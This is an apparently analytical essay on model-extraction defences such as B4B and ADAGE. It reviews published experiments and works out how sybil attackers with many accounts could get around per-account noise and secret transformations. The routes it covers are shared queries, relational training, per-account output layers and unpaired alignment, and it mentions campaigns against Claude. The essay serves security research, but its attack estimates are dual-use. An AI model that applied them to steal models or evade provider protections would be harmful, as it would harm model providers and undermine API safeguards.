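Other fields use such chains routinely. *Local2Global* (Jeub, Colavizza and colleagues, 2022) computes representations for overlapping parts of a network separately, then joins them in one coordinate system. The method requires at least d + 1 shared points for each link between two parts. The links must connect all the parts, but some pairs can be connected only through other parts.

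Errors build up along a chain, but much more slowly than super-exponentially. Barooah and Hespanha (2009), in *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, studied sensors whose positions are measured only relative to their neighbours. Along a single path, the error variances add up, so the total variance grows in proportion to the number of links. Maps are multiplied along a chain rather than added like positions, so the result carries over only if each map's error is small and the keys don't stretch the space very unevenly. In that case, nine links give about nine times the variance of one, or three times the typical error (own calculation).

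Additional links can reduce the error. *A Solution for Multi-Alignment by Transformation Synchronisation* (2014) points out that when the maps are noisy, converting from A to B to C can give a different result from converting directly from A to C. Its method adjusts all the maps until they agree, which removes some of the noise.

The number of maps is a less serious weakness of the chain than the pictures used to fit them. Suppose that B's subject is vehicles and C's is buildings. The attacker uses pictures of buildings to fit the map from C to B, and pictures of vehicles to fit the map from B to A. The second map then has to convert replies for buildings to bring them into A's format, and it may do this badly if those replies vary in directions that replies for vehicles don't. The attacker can avoid this by sharing varied pictures along the whole chain, but that raises every account's coverage.

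In the third strategy, every account sends pictures of its own subject and a set of pictures common to all accounts. Dubiński and colleagues give account A's pictures as an example of a common set, but a set with a single subject would cause the same problem as in the chain. A varied set avoids this problem. The attacker can then fit a map directly from each account's outputs to A's, so errors don't accumulate from one account to the next.

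A common set also becomes more attractive with more accounts, at least if the attacker can make enough queries to cover the repeats. Each new account adds s repeated queries but lets the attacker divide the subjects more finely. With 2,500 shared pictures, going from three accounts to ten would lower each account's coverage from about 55% to 46% and its noise from 0.014 to 0.003 (own calculation).

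## What have the experiments found?

When Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B, honest customers lost almost no accuracy, and every thief got a poor copy, whether they used one account or six. But the noise explains most of the damage to the copies, so the test gives little evidence about whether the transformations work. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Still Steal Your Encoder*, have since reported an attack that bypasses the whole defence.

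### How the test worked

The victim was a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet, and the thief sent it up to 100,000 images from the same dataset. The thief trained a copy with InfoNCE, a loss function that is lower when the copy's representation of an image is closer to SimSiam's representation of that image than to its representations of other images. To score the copy, Dubiński and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its representations for each of four downstream tasks.

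The API used B4B's main settings and gave each account its own random affine map. A thief with two accounts first sent the same 10,000 pictures from both, then fitted a linear map to the replies. Thieves with three to six accounts split the same total of 100,000 queries among their accounts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| User | Defence | Queries | CIFAR10 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
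|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | none | whole task | 90.41 | 95.08 | 75.47 | 91.22 |
| Honest customer | B4B | whole task | 90.24 | 95.05 | 74.96 | 91.70 |
| Thief, one account | none | 50,000 | 65.20 | 64.90 | 63.10 | 88.50 |
| Thief, one account | B4B | 50,000 | 35.72 | 31.54 | 19.74 | 70.01 |
| Thief, one account | none | 100,000 | 68.10 | 63.10 | 61.50 | 89.00 |
| Thief, one account | B4B | 100,000 | 12.01 | 13.94 | 19.96 | 69.63 |
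| Thief, two accounts | B4B | 2 × 50,000 | 39.56 | 38.50 | 23.41 | 77.01 |
| Thief, three accounts | B4B | 3 × 33,300 | 33.87 | 38.57 | 21.16 | 72.95 |
| Thief, four accounts | B4B | 4 × 25,000 | 33.98 | 34.52 | 21.21 | 70.71 |
| Thief, five accounts | B4B | 5 × 20,000 | 32.65 | 32.45 | 29.63 | 70.12 |
| Thief, six accounts | B4B | 6 × 16,700 | 26.62 | 26.85 | 24.32 | 70.51 |

All the copies that thieves made under B4B were close to worthless compared with simple baselines that use no encoder. On CIFAR10, guessing gets 10% accuracy, and a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels gets roughly 40%. On SVHN, always answering "1" gets about 19.6%, because 1 is the most common digit in the test set.

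### One account

With 50,000 queries, B4B cut the CIFAR10 accuracy of a copy made through a single account from 65.2% to 35.72%. With 100,000 queries, accuracy fell to 12.01% because the later replies contained more noise. The lower figure applies to a thief who trains on every reply, but one who noticed the noise could keep only the first 50,000.

The choice of pictures also made a large difference. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the single-account theft with 100,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web. The copy reached 64.92% without a defence and 40.96% with B4B. The 40.96% is higher than the score of any sybil attacker in the main test, all of whom used ImageNet. Dubiński and colleagues count the 24-point drop as a success for B4B, but they don't explain why the same number of ImageNet queries did so much worse.

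The most convincing result is the comparison of B4B with constant noise. When the API added noise with a σ of 10 to every reply, a thief with 50,000 queries reached 36.32% accuracy on CIFAR10 and an honest customer reached 65.11%. B4B held the thief to a similar 35.72% but left the honest customer with 90.24%. With a constant σ of 0.1, neither user lost as much as half a percentage point.

These two noise levels differ by a factor of 100, and the test included nothing in between. Xu and colleagues left the same gap in a similar comparison for ADAGE, their defence of graph networks, by setting σ to 0.05 and 5. An intermediate level might be a reasonable compromise that hurts thieves more than honest customers, though it would probably still do worse than B4B.

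B4B also worked on DINO, with α at 1,000 and β at 60%. An honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 94.51% to 94.25%. A thief using one account got 42.02% with 50,000 queries and 19.27% with 100,000, compared with 67.92% and 75.07% without the defence. A thief using two accounts, with 50,000 queries each, got 45.56%.

### Several accounts

Against SimSiam, a thief using two accounts scored 39.56%, while a thief making the same total number of queries from one account scored 12.01%. However, the two-account score was only about 4 percentage points higher than that of a thief who used one account and stopped at 50,000 queries.

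The second account's replies were of some use to the thief despite B4B's transformations. For SimSiam, they raised the copy's accuracy by 3.8 points, although the thief had to convert them and 10,000 of them were for repeated pictures. Without a defence, 50,000 extra queries raised it by 2.9 points, so the SimSiam results show no clear loss from conversion. For DINO, the second account added 3.5 points under B4B, while the extra queries added 7.2 without a defence.

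Noise caused most of the harm. A secret transformation barely hinders a thief with one account, so the fall from 65.2% to 35.72% must be almost entirely due to noise. Each of the two sybil accounts also sent 50,000 varied pictures and would have received about the same noise. Dubiński and colleagues don't report a sybil attack against the noise alone, which would be needed to measure what the transformations add.

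The six-account result is better evidence that the transformations work. If each additional account repeated 10,000 pictures, the six accounts together sent 50,000 different pictures, as many as the single account whose copy scored 35.72%. Each of the six sent fewer queries than that account and so would have received no more noise, but their copy scored only 26.62%. Errors in converting outputs between accounts could explain the 9-point difference.

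Chance could also explain some of these results. The paper gives a spread of less than 0.1 points for each, but accuracy on SVHN rises from 21.21% with four accounts to 29.63% with five, then falls to 24.32% with six. There is no obvious reason for it to peak at five. The spread may come from retraining the classifier rather than repeating the theft, in which case it greatly understates the uncertainty.

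### Stricter settings

Dubiński and colleagues also tried settings that add more noise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 in per cent, with the number of sybil accounts in brackets.

| Settings | Honest customer | One account, 50,000 queries | One account, 100,000 queries | Sybil accounts, 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 90.24 | 35.72 | 12.01 | 39.56 (2) |
| λ = 0.0001 | 90.02 | 28.22 | 17.73 | 33.43 (2) |
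| β = 50% | 90.27 | 15.52 | 16.27 | 30.14 (2) |
| β = 30% | 88.10 | 30.82 | 9.57 | 29.15 (2) |
| β = 30%, α = 0.1 | 90.17 | 19.95 | 10.35 | 33.15 (4) |

Only the setting with β at 30% and α at 1 cost honest customers more than half a point on CIFAR10.

One result in the table makes little sense. Lowering β from 50% to 30% adds noise at every level of coverage, but the accuracy of the copy made with 50,000 queries rose from 15.52% to 30.82%. With β at 30%, the formula sets the noise's σ to 1 at 30% coverage and to a million at 60%. An account that sends varied pictures would pass 30% coverage after about 1,500 queries if the pictures were spread evenly over the buckets, and somewhat later in practice (own calculation). The great majority of the 50,000 replies must therefore have been useless, yet the copy still scored over 30%.

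A score of about 30% on CIFAR10 is therefore weak evidence that the copy learned anything from the victim. Even an untrained network's outputs depend on the picture, and a linear classifier can make some use of them. Training on noise may leave the outputs usable in one run and not in another. If so, the copies that scored 12% and 39% are both largely useless, and "three times as well" exaggerates what the second account achieved.

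### Attacks that the test left out

Dubiński and colleagues report no test of the attack that the transformations are meant to stop, in which the attacker splits the pictures among accounts by subject. All their sybil attackers drew pictures from the whole of ImageNet, and the results show no sign that any account received clean replies.

The attackers also probably shared far more pictures than they needed to. According to the estimates in the previous section, about 2,500 varied pictures are enough for a good conversion, and sharing 10,000 makes it worse. If an attacker divided the same 100,000 queries among 20 accounts and sent the same 2,500 pictures from every account, each account would send 5,000 queries and the attacker would end up with 52,500 different pictures. The noise would stay below a σ of about 0.05 (own calculation).

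In the constant-noise test, twice that much noise lowered a thief's accuracy only from 65.2% to 64.9%. So this attacker's copy should be almost as good as one made from an undefended encoder with 50,000 queries. This prediction depends on the earlier assumptions, especially that the keys don't stretch some directions much more than others. Random affine maps may well do this, which would make the conversion errors larger. But the prediction would be easy to test, because SimSiam is public and Dubiński and colleagues also used 100,000 queries.

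The researchers stopped at six accounts because they expected more accounts to do worse. That expectation depends on the fixed total and the 10,000 shared pictures.

Dubiński and colleagues tried only linear models for the conversion, although they mention that an attacker could train a neural network instead. This hardly matters for affine keys, since the correct conversion is itself an affine map, but a neural network might find a better approximation for binary codes. The main test included only thefts against affine keys, so the transformation that best resisted conversion was never tested against a complete attack on an encoder.

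Attackers could also improve how they train the copy. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) describes an encoder-stealing attack that gives each picture one fixed target throughout training. The attack needs less than 10% of the queries used by attacks that keep querying the encoder during training. Against an encoder trained on CIFAR10, it also beat the method of Sha and colleagues by 1.22% on average. B4B's thief already queried each picture only once, so the saving against B4B would be smaller. Any saving would still help a sybil attacker, because fewer queries cost less and fill fewer buckets.

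### Tests on graph networks

ADAGE uses B4B's noise formula but measures coverage by counting how many of a graph's *communities*, or groups of closely connected members, an account's queries have reached. Xu and colleagues tested it on a network of 3,025 research papers. With about 226 queries to a model that returned representations, an attacker's copy reached 87.26% accuracy when the model was undefended and 31.96% when ADAGE protected it.

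One of their attackers knew the communities and kept mostly to one of them, like a sybil account that sends pictures of only one subject. The attacker's copy reached 55.17%. The attacker avoided much of the noise but learned too little about the rest of the graph. An attacker with one such account for each community would get varied data with little noise, leaving only the transformations as a defence.

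Xu and colleagues tested how well the transformations resist an attacker with two accounts. The attacker tried to convert replies of only two numbers each, which they expected to be the easiest to convert. For one model, the conversion stayed poor until the accounts shared more than 80% of the attacker's papers, or over 700 queries (own calculation). They conclude that conversion is difficult and costly.

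But without noise, three shared queries are enough to convert one account's pairs of numbers into another's, as in the earlier example. If 700 queries didn't produce a good conversion, the secret keys are unlikely to be the reason. Noise may be one cause, and t-SNE, the method that reduced the replies to two numbers, may be another. t-SNE arranges a whole set of points at once and can produce a different layout each time, so two accounts' replies could differ in ways that no affine map can correct. If t-SNE is the cause, the result can't be extended to ordinary representations with hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues also tested attackers with more accounts and report that the defence still discouraged them.

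They also tested an attack that the tests of B4B don't cover, in which the attacker sends the same query many times and averages the replies. Up to 200 repetitions made little difference. With 2,000, the attacker's copy of the model improved, but its accuracy was still about 14% below that of a copy of the undefended model. Repeating the query 2,000 times for each of 226 papers takes 452,000 queries (own calculation), a very large number for such a small graph.

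Averaging 200 replies should reduce random noise about fourteenfold, so the original noise must have been far above the level that ruins a copy. A thief who faces milder noise would need fewer repetitions, and repeating a query doesn't raise coverage. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the same noise each time a query is repeated. This may not be enough for images, because the API would treat a slightly cropped picture as a new query even though the encoder gives it nearly the same representation as the original.

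### BESA and the removal of noise

Instead of averaging replies, an attacker can train a model to clean them. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained 128 encoders on public data and applied several known defences to the outputs, which gave them pairs of clean and altered representations. For each defence, they used these pairs to train a classifier to recognise its effects and a neural network to reverse them. When stealing an encoder, the attacker first identifies the defence, then cleans each reply before training the copy on it.

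Ren and colleagues tested BESA against three defences: keeping only the largest numbers in a representation, rounding the numbers, and adding noise. They combined BESA with three existing attacks and reported accuracy gains of up to 24.63 percentage points. The largest gain was for one attack on handwritten digits, where accuracy rose from 71.24% to 95.87% against rounding combined with noise. On CIFAR10, the largest gain was 16.26 points, from 62.33% to 78.59%, against noise alone.

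BESA also helped against a defence the attacker had not prepared for. After training on the other two defences, it raised accuracy on CIFAR10 against the noise defence by 5 to 11 points, depending on the attack. Training the cleaning network for CIFAR10 took almost six hours on two consumer graphics cards, and an attacker can reuse the network against other encoders.

There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The main results don't include thefts from undefended encoders, so they don't show how much of the lost accuracy BESA recovered. The scores without BESA also vary in ways that are hard to explain. One attack scored 79.65% on handwritten digits in the main test of the largest-numbers defence but 57.43% in the test of unfamiliar defences, although the defence was apparently the same and BESA's training can't affect an attack that doesn't use BESA.

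Ren and colleagues mention B4B but didn't test BESA against it. Their tests used noise with a σ of about 0.45. Under B4B's main settings, an account would receive that much noise at about 75% coverage (own calculation). Their encoders differ from SimSiam, so the same σ may do more or less harm. Still, if a similar method could remove much of the noise from B4B's outputs, a single account could collect many more useful replies.

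Such an attacker can train on noise because its general form is predictable, but training on transformations with other random keys doesn't reveal a particular account's key. BESA's cleaning network might also rely on regularities in ordinary representations, such as many values near zero, that an affine map destroys. If the network still worked on transformed outputs, it would also help the sybil attack, because cleaner shared replies allow a more accurate conversion between accounts.

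Ren and colleagues suggest defending against BESA by limiting how often each user can query the encoder and by looking for unusual behaviour. Both are per-account defences, so an attacker could weaken them by spreading queries across many accounts.

### An attack on B4B itself

Xiao and colleagues presented their attack at a conference in October 2025 and published the paper in January 2026. In the abstract, they report that the attack bypasses B4B's coverage tracking, noise and transformations. They call it the first attack to do so and write that the stolen encoder "performs almost as well as the original".

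If Xiao and colleagues mean that their copy did almost as well as the original on tests like CIFAR10, their attack did more than defeat B4B, because in the test by Dubiński and colleagues even copies of an undefended SimSiam fell far short of the original on CIFAR10. To get that close, Xiao and colleagues would need more queries, a better way of training the copy, or an encoder or test that makes copying easier. Any of these could raise a copy's accuracy even if B4B still did some harm. The best way to judge the attack's effect on B4B is therefore to run the same attack with and without the defence and compare the copies.

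The claim that B4B can fail is still plausible. The estimates for 20 accounts also suggest that it can, and they require only ordinary least squares and a sensible number of shared pictures.

Dubiński and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. Two of them, Boenisch and Dziedzic, also co-wrote ADAGE, which appeared at a conference in June 2026. ADAGE still relies on B4B's transformations and doesn't mention the attack by Xiao and colleagues.

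Other work on sybil attacks from 2026 has concentrated on detectors. Khilar, and separately Schwarzer and colleagues, tested whether a provider can recognise queries from many accounts, but neither study altered each account's outputs. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) analyses an attacker who divides the queries into non-overlapping sets, each too small for a statistical test. Under B4B, this attacker would have no shared queries for learning how to convert one account's outputs into another's, and would have to train the copy on outputs in several formats.

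## Can a copy be trained without undoing the transformations?

An attacker can probably train a copy without undoing the transformations, as long as each account sends enough queries. Dubiński and colleagues assume that a sybil attacker must convert all the replies into one format before training on them, and every strategy they consider includes that step. An attacker could avoid it in at least four ways. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them against B4B, unless the attack by Xiao and colleagues uses one, but researchers have tried methods similar to all four for other purposes. The transformations would still make accounts that send few queries nearly useless to an attacker, at least with some kinds of key.

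### What helps the customer helps the thief

A transformation has to leave the representations useful to honest customers, and an attacker can use whatever it preserves for them. This is proved for a single account with an affine key, where every linear classifier on the original representations has an exact equivalent on the transformed ones.

Replies from several accounts conflict only in their format, since they all describe the same encoder's arrangement of pictures. An attacker could therefore look for a training method that is unaffected by the format. This extension to several accounts is only a theoretical argument, and it gives no reason to think that such training is easy or that it works with few replies.

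### Training on distances and angles

Existing attacks on encoders, such as *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, compare each of the copy's outputs directly with the victim's reply, so they need all the replies in one format. A copy could instead learn the distances between representations, which are the same in every account if the keys only shuffle the numbers within each representation. For example, suppose two pictures have the representations (2, −1, 3) and (0, 1, 2), which are a distance of 3 apart. If one account's key shuffles them into (3, 2, −1) and (2, 0, 1), and another's into (−1, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 0), the distance is still 3 in both accounts.

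The method comes from Park, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, who wanted to train small models from large ones. For each pair of pictures in a batch, they computed

|tᵢ − tⱼ| / μ,

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the large model's outputs and μ is the average distance in the batch. They trained the small model to match these ratios, or to match the angles formed by three pictures at a time. Neither an added vector nor a change of scale affects these ratios. An attacker would only have to make sure that each batch came from a single account.

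Park and colleagues tested how often a picture's nearest neighbour showed the same species of bird. The large model, which returned 512 numbers, was right 61.2% of the time. A small model that returned 128 numbers scored 60.9% when trained only on the large model's angles and 53.9% when trained on labels in the ordinary way. On pictures of cars, a small model trained on both distances and angles scored 82.5%, compared with 77.2% for the large model. So relations alone can be enough to train a good model, although the small models had already been trained on ImageNet, and Park and colleagues still used labels to choose the pictures in each batch.

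If the keys are rotations, this method gets around both of B4B's measures in theory. An attacker could send 1,000 varied pictures from each of 100 accounts, which keeps the noise negligible, and train on the distances within each account without sending any picture from more than one account. This would give about 50 million distances. One account with 100,000 clean replies would give 5 billion (own calculation), but many of those would be redundant.

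Affine keys should be better because they can change distances, but how much they change them depends on how the provider draws the keys. If the provider fills the matrix with independent random numbers from a bell curve, it changes the length of any given vector by only about 1.6% relative to the average (own calculation for 2,048 numbers). Such a key looks thoroughly scrambled but leaves distances almost intact, an effect known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss phenomenon. To hide the distances, the matrix has to stretch some important directions much more than others, which slows down customers' training.

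An attacker can also correct for the stretching by rescaling each account's replies until they vary equally in all directions, as a customer does when using the Mahalanobis distance. If all the accounts send the same mix of pictures, the rescaled replies differ only by a rotation. But this requires more than 2,048 replies per account, and many more to do accurately. With 10,000, the attacker's estimate of the variance in some directions would still be 0.3 or 2.1 times the true value (own calculation for normally distributed data).

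The weak point of relational training is that no account's replies show the distance between its own pictures and another account's. If one account sends only animals and another only vehicles, the replies don't determine where the animals lie relative to the vehicles. The accounts' pictures therefore have to overlap in subject, though they don't have to be identical.

### One copy with an output layer for each account

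Instead of avoiding the formats, the attacker can let the copy learn them. The copy has one shared network g, which does most of the work, and a small output layer for each account. The layer for account k has a matrix Wₖ and a vector vₖ, and training minimises the total of

|Wₖ g(q) + vₖ − Tₖ(f(q))|²

over all accounts and their queries. If the keys are affine and the replies contain no noise, a perfect solution exists, in which g equals f and each output layer equals the account's key. The conflict that spoils ordinary training is gone. After training, the attacker throws the output layers away and keeps g.

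Developers already train image encoders this way from several models at once. *AM-RADIO* introduced the approach in 2024, according to *GRAFT* (2026). *RADIO1D* (2026) describes the output layers as small neural networks that convert the shared features into each original model's format. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) combined three large vision models, SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM3, into one encoder. The encoder has a fraction of DINOv3's parameters but was competitive with it on tasks that require details from every part of a picture.

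Learning from three unrelated models should be harder than learning from one model in several formats, but a sybil attacker is worse off in two other ways. First, in the standard method, as *SigLino* (2025) describes it, all the original models process the same pictures, so each picture has an output in every format. Sybil accounts would mostly send different pictures. Second, there would be many more formats, and *DUNE* (2025) points out that the output layers' parameters grow in proportion to the number of models. At 4.2 million parameters per account, 100 accounts would need 420 million (own calculation), compared with roughly 25 million for the whole of a ResNet50, the type of network in the SimSiam encoder.

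A split by subject causes the same problem here as in relational training. If account 1 sends only animals, the shared network can rotate all its outputs for animals and the output layer can rotate them back without changing the training error. Reducing the error therefore doesn't require the network to place animals and vehicles correctly relative to each other. The network might do so anyway, because animals and vehicles share edges, textures and backgrounds, but this is a guess that needs testing.

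### How large does an account have to be?

As with shared queries, an affine key for 2,048 numbers takes 2,049 replies to determine, so an account's first 2,049 replies go entirely towards learning it. For any two sets of 2,049 representations, neither of which lies in a hyperplane, exactly one invertible affine map converts the first set into the second. So whatever the encoder's real outputs were, some key would have produced the replies the attacker sees, and those replies contain no evidence about how the encoder arranges those pictures.

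With n replies, the share that remains for learning about the encoder is

1 − 2,049/n.

By this count, output layers and shared queries both use up the equivalent of 2,049 replies for each account after the first. If 20 accounts send 5,000 queries each, the attacker has the equivalent of about 61,000 replies from a single account (own calculation). With output layers, though, every query can use a new picture, so the accounts do not have to repeat one another's queries, a pattern a provider might notice.

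If the representations vary in only k directions, a smaller output layer is enough and the minimum falls to k + 1 replies. *ROSETTA* (2026) similarly aligns two encoders from few observations, since a low effective rank leaves fewer parameters to estimate. The table shows how much of an account's data is left after subtracting the amount needed to estimate the key (own calculation). The last column is for a rotation without an added vector.

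| Replies per account | Affine key, 2,048 directions | Affine key, 512 directions | Affine key, 100 directions | Rotation, 2,048 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 670 | 0% | 23% | 85% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 49% | 90% | 24% |
| 2,500 | 18% | 79% | 96% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 59% | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 96% | 99% | 99.8% | 98% |

The February campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, someone stealing an encoder would learn nothing if the encoder used all 2,048 directions, but would keep most of the data if it used only 100. This defence therefore depends more on how many directions the encoder uses than on how many it returns. Noise raises the minimum number of queries needed per account.

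The zeros in the table also assume that the attacker knows nothing about how the provider draws its keys. If the matrices are filled with independent random numbers, an attacker can work out approximate distances from even a small account. The percentages count all numbers equally, but the few that survive a rotation may well be among the most useful.

A provider who accepts these limits gains protection against Sybil attacks that a quota alone doesn't offer. Without transformations, a thousand accounts with 100 queries each are as useful to an attacker as one account with 100,000, but well-chosen affine keys and an encoder that uses many directions make the thousand accounts almost useless. The honest shop with a few thousand product photos loses almost nothing, because it never needs to learn the key.

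### A public encoder as a common reference

The attacker can also link accounts that have no pictures in common by running every picture through a free public encoder. The encoder's outputs give the attacker a common reference to pair with each account's replies for the same pictures.

The simplest version converts every account's replies into the public encoder's format. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tried this with brain scans from eight people who had looked at photographs, using different training photographs for each person. They converted the scans into a public image encoder's format, then took one person's response to a photo and searched 515 candidates for another person's response to the same photo. They found it 44% to 48% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.2% by guessing.

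This works, but it throws away whatever the public encoder doesn't capture, which is exactly what a thief would want to steal. A less direct version avoids the loss. For each account k, the attacker fits a linear map Cₖ that predicts the account's replies from the public encoder's outputs. With enough data, Cₖ equals AₖC, where Aₖ is the matrix in the account's key and C is the same for all accounts that send the same mix of pictures. If C is invertible, then

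C₁C₂⁻¹ = A₁A₂⁻¹,

which is the matrix that converts account 2's replies into account 1's format (own derivation). The public encoder doesn't have to be a good match for the victim. A poor match just means that the predictions are noisier and the attacker needs more replies.

It is unclear how good a match an attacker can expect. *DuoJEPA* (2026) trained two satellite-image encoders independently and tried to map one to the other. The best rotation matched only 7% to 11% of the images correctly, and a more flexible linear map matched 28% to 32%, compared with 0.25% expected by chance. ROSETTA goes further and states that no single linear map is enough to connect independently trained encoders. The usefulness of this route is also limited because a public encoder that is more similar to the victim's encoder works better as a reference, but also gives an attacker less reason to steal the victim's.

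### Aligning accounts without common pictures

Two sets of representations can sometimes be matched by their shape alone, without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders with a method called *vec2vec*. They gave it a million representations from each of two encoders, with no texts in common between the two sets.

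Vec2vec has an input layer for each encoder, a shared network in the middle and an output layer for each encoder, so it can translate in both directions. Its training combines four goals:

1. A second network tries to tell translated representations from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
2. A representation that passes through the shared network and back into its own format should come out unchanged.
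3. A representation translated into the other format and back should also return to where it started.
4. Translation should preserve the similarities between representations.

Jha and colleagues then translated the representations of new texts and compared each translation with 8,192 candidates. For 20 combinations of five text encoders, the nearest candidate was the correct match 82% to 100% of the time.

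The method failed in several other tests. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy fell as low as 1% for some pairs of encoders. With CLIP, an encoder trained on both pictures and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Reducing the number of representations from one of the encoders also lowered accuracy, which in one test was still 81% with 50,000 but only 1% with 10,000.

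*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces most of this with a simpler procedure. It sorts each set of representations into about 20 clusters, then matches clusters between the sets by how similar each is to the others in its own set. It uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair up representations roughly, fits a rotation to these pairs and then refines it. With about 26,000 texts per encoder, it found the right partner 96% to 100% of the time for the same 20 combinations. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. The new method occasionally settled on a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy.

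The brain scans are the closest published case to a set of sybil accounts, because they come in eight noisy formats with different pictures in each. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues applied Dar's method to every pair of people and found the right partner 78% of the time. Making all the rotations mutually consistent raised this to 82%. Methods that could use up to 485 shared photos per pair reached about 88%, only about six points higher.

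Two accounts on one API should be easier to align than two people or two encoders, because their underlying representations have the same shape. A sybil attacker also knows which picture produced each reply, while Jha and colleagues assumed an attacker who has only the representations. Knowing the pictures helps because shape isn't always enough. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that the averages and covariances of rescaled representations can't reveal a rotation, so any method that uses only the representations has to rely on finer structure such as clusters. If the representations followed a perfect bell curve with equal spread in all directions, they would have no such structure. But an attacker who knows the pictures could still pair one account's reply to a terrier picture with another account's reply to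 a similar one.

B4B's coverage penalty is a more serious obstacle to unpaired alignment than to alignment with shared queries. Unpaired alignment assumes that both sets come from the same mix of inputs, so an attacker can't split the queries between accounts by subject. An account that sent 26,000 varied pictures, as many as Dar had texts, would stay below the 80% coverage that ImageNet pictures reached after roughly 100,000 queries, which would keep the σ of its noise below 1. But it would cover more of the space than an account that shares 2,500 pictures, so its replies would be noisier. Two accounts on the same encoder may need far fewer replies than Dar's pairs of different encoders did, but nobody appears to have measured this.

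### Could other transformations do better?

Binary codes resisted conversion best in the tests by Dubiński and colleagues, but they may protect poorly against relational training. Codes whose boundaries pass through the origin roughly preserve the angles between the original outputs. With 2,048 bits, the share of bits that differ between two codes gives the angle with a typical error of at most 2 degrees (own calculation). Every account's codes give estimates of the same angles, so an attacker could train on them without converting anything. Binary codes would then provide little protection while lowering honest customers' accuracy on house numbers by as much as 11 points.

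Another option is a non-linear key, such as a small random neural network for each account. Customers would lose the guarantee that an equivalent linear classifier exists, though many might not notice. *Shared Semantic Codebook Distillation for Unpaired Cross-Modal Medical Classification* (2026) passed a model's outputs through a fixed random two-layer network and found that the classes stayed largely separate. The thief would benefit from this separation too, and could use a non-linear output layer for each account, as RADIO1D does. With two full layers instead of one, the key would have twice as many unknowns, which suggests a minimum of about 4,100 replies per account (own calculation). A non-linear key may therefore raise the minimum account size, but also the number of labelled examples customers need to train their classifiers.

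More noise would hinder all four routes, but it also affects honest customers. In the strictest setting tested for B4B, an honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by 2.3 points. Attackers may also be able to remove part of the noise, as Ren and colleagues did against other defences.

The only objection that challenges the preservation argument itself is that the provider could preserve less. A linear classifier for ten kinds of product uses at most nine directions of the space, because only the differences between the ten scores matter. A provider that knew the shop's task could return only the nine numbers along those directions. The shop's classifier would work as well as before, but a thief would get nine numbers per reply instead of 2,048, so collecting as many numbers would take about 228 times as many queries (own calculation). The minimum account size would stay at about 2,049 replies,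 because each of the nine numbers depends on its own 2,049 unknowns.

The provider would first have to learn each customer's task, probably from labelled examples that the customer may not want to share. A shop that added an eleventh category would need a new transformation. Customers who use representations for search, or who are still exploring their data, have no fixed task to declare, and a thief could declare a false one. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a milder version, an extra layer that keeps quality high only in popular regions. It doesn't require customers to declare anything, but it would harm those with unusual tasks, who may most need a general encoder.

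## What can be changed account by account when the output is a label or text?

A provider can't scramble a label or a sentence differently for each account, because customers have to read it. It can add small errors that differ by account, but an attacker with several accounts can compare the answers and remove most of the errors. The provider can more freely change the parts of an output that customers never read. In 2026, Anthropic began to tie the encrypted reasoning of several Claude models to the account that produced it, so unrelated accounts can't use it. A provider can also give worse answers to accounts it suspects, or hide marks in its text that show which account leaked it.

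### Labels and words have public meanings

A shop that uses an encoder doesn't need to know what any of the 2,048 numbers means, because it fits a classifier to whatever format its account receives. The label "shoe", however, is useful only because it means the same thing to the shop and the provider. If the provider secretly swapped the labels, so that the shop's account received "truck" for every shoe, the shop would need a dictionary to undo the swap, and an attacker who opened an account would get one too.

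Withholding the dictionary wouldn't help, because the shop or a thief could work it out by sending one picture they recognise for each label. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, this takes about 1,000 pictures per account. The accounts don't have to send the same pictures, since anyone can see that a picture shows a truck.

The provider has a little more freedom to change probabilities. It could raise every probability to a secret power a, different for each account, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With a = 2, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%, and the most likely label stays the same. But this only multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities by a, so an attacker with two accounts needs to send only one query from both to learn how to convert one account's answers into the other's (own calculation). Changing the probabilities would also mislead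 customers who rely on them, for example to decide which cases a person should check.

With text, the provider could phrase answers formally for one account and casually for another, but the pooled answers wouldn't conflict the way rotated representations do. A language model learns a probability for each possible next word, so it can learn two good answers to a question without blending them, whereas a copy of an encoder ends up with an average of the formats. An attacker who wants a single style can also have another model rewrite the answers.

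### Errors that differ by account average out

Suppose that k accounts send the same query and each receives the correct number plus independent noise with variance σ². The average of the k replies has a variance of

kσ² / k² = σ² / k,

so its typical error is σ/√k. With 100 accounts, the noise falls to a tenth. Under B4B, the attacker would first have to convert the replies into one format. A classifier that returns ordinary probabilities puts no such obstacle in the way.

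Labels can't be averaged, but the attacker can take a vote. If the API gives each account a random false label for a share p of its queries, a vote among three accounts can go wrong only when at least two of the labels are false. The probability of this is

3p² − 2p³.

The table gives the corresponding figures for larger numbers of accounts (own calculation). They are upper limits, because false labels that differ from one another don't add up to a majority.

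| Accounts that send the same picture | Wrong votes if 5% of labels are false | Wrong votes if 20% of labels are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2% |

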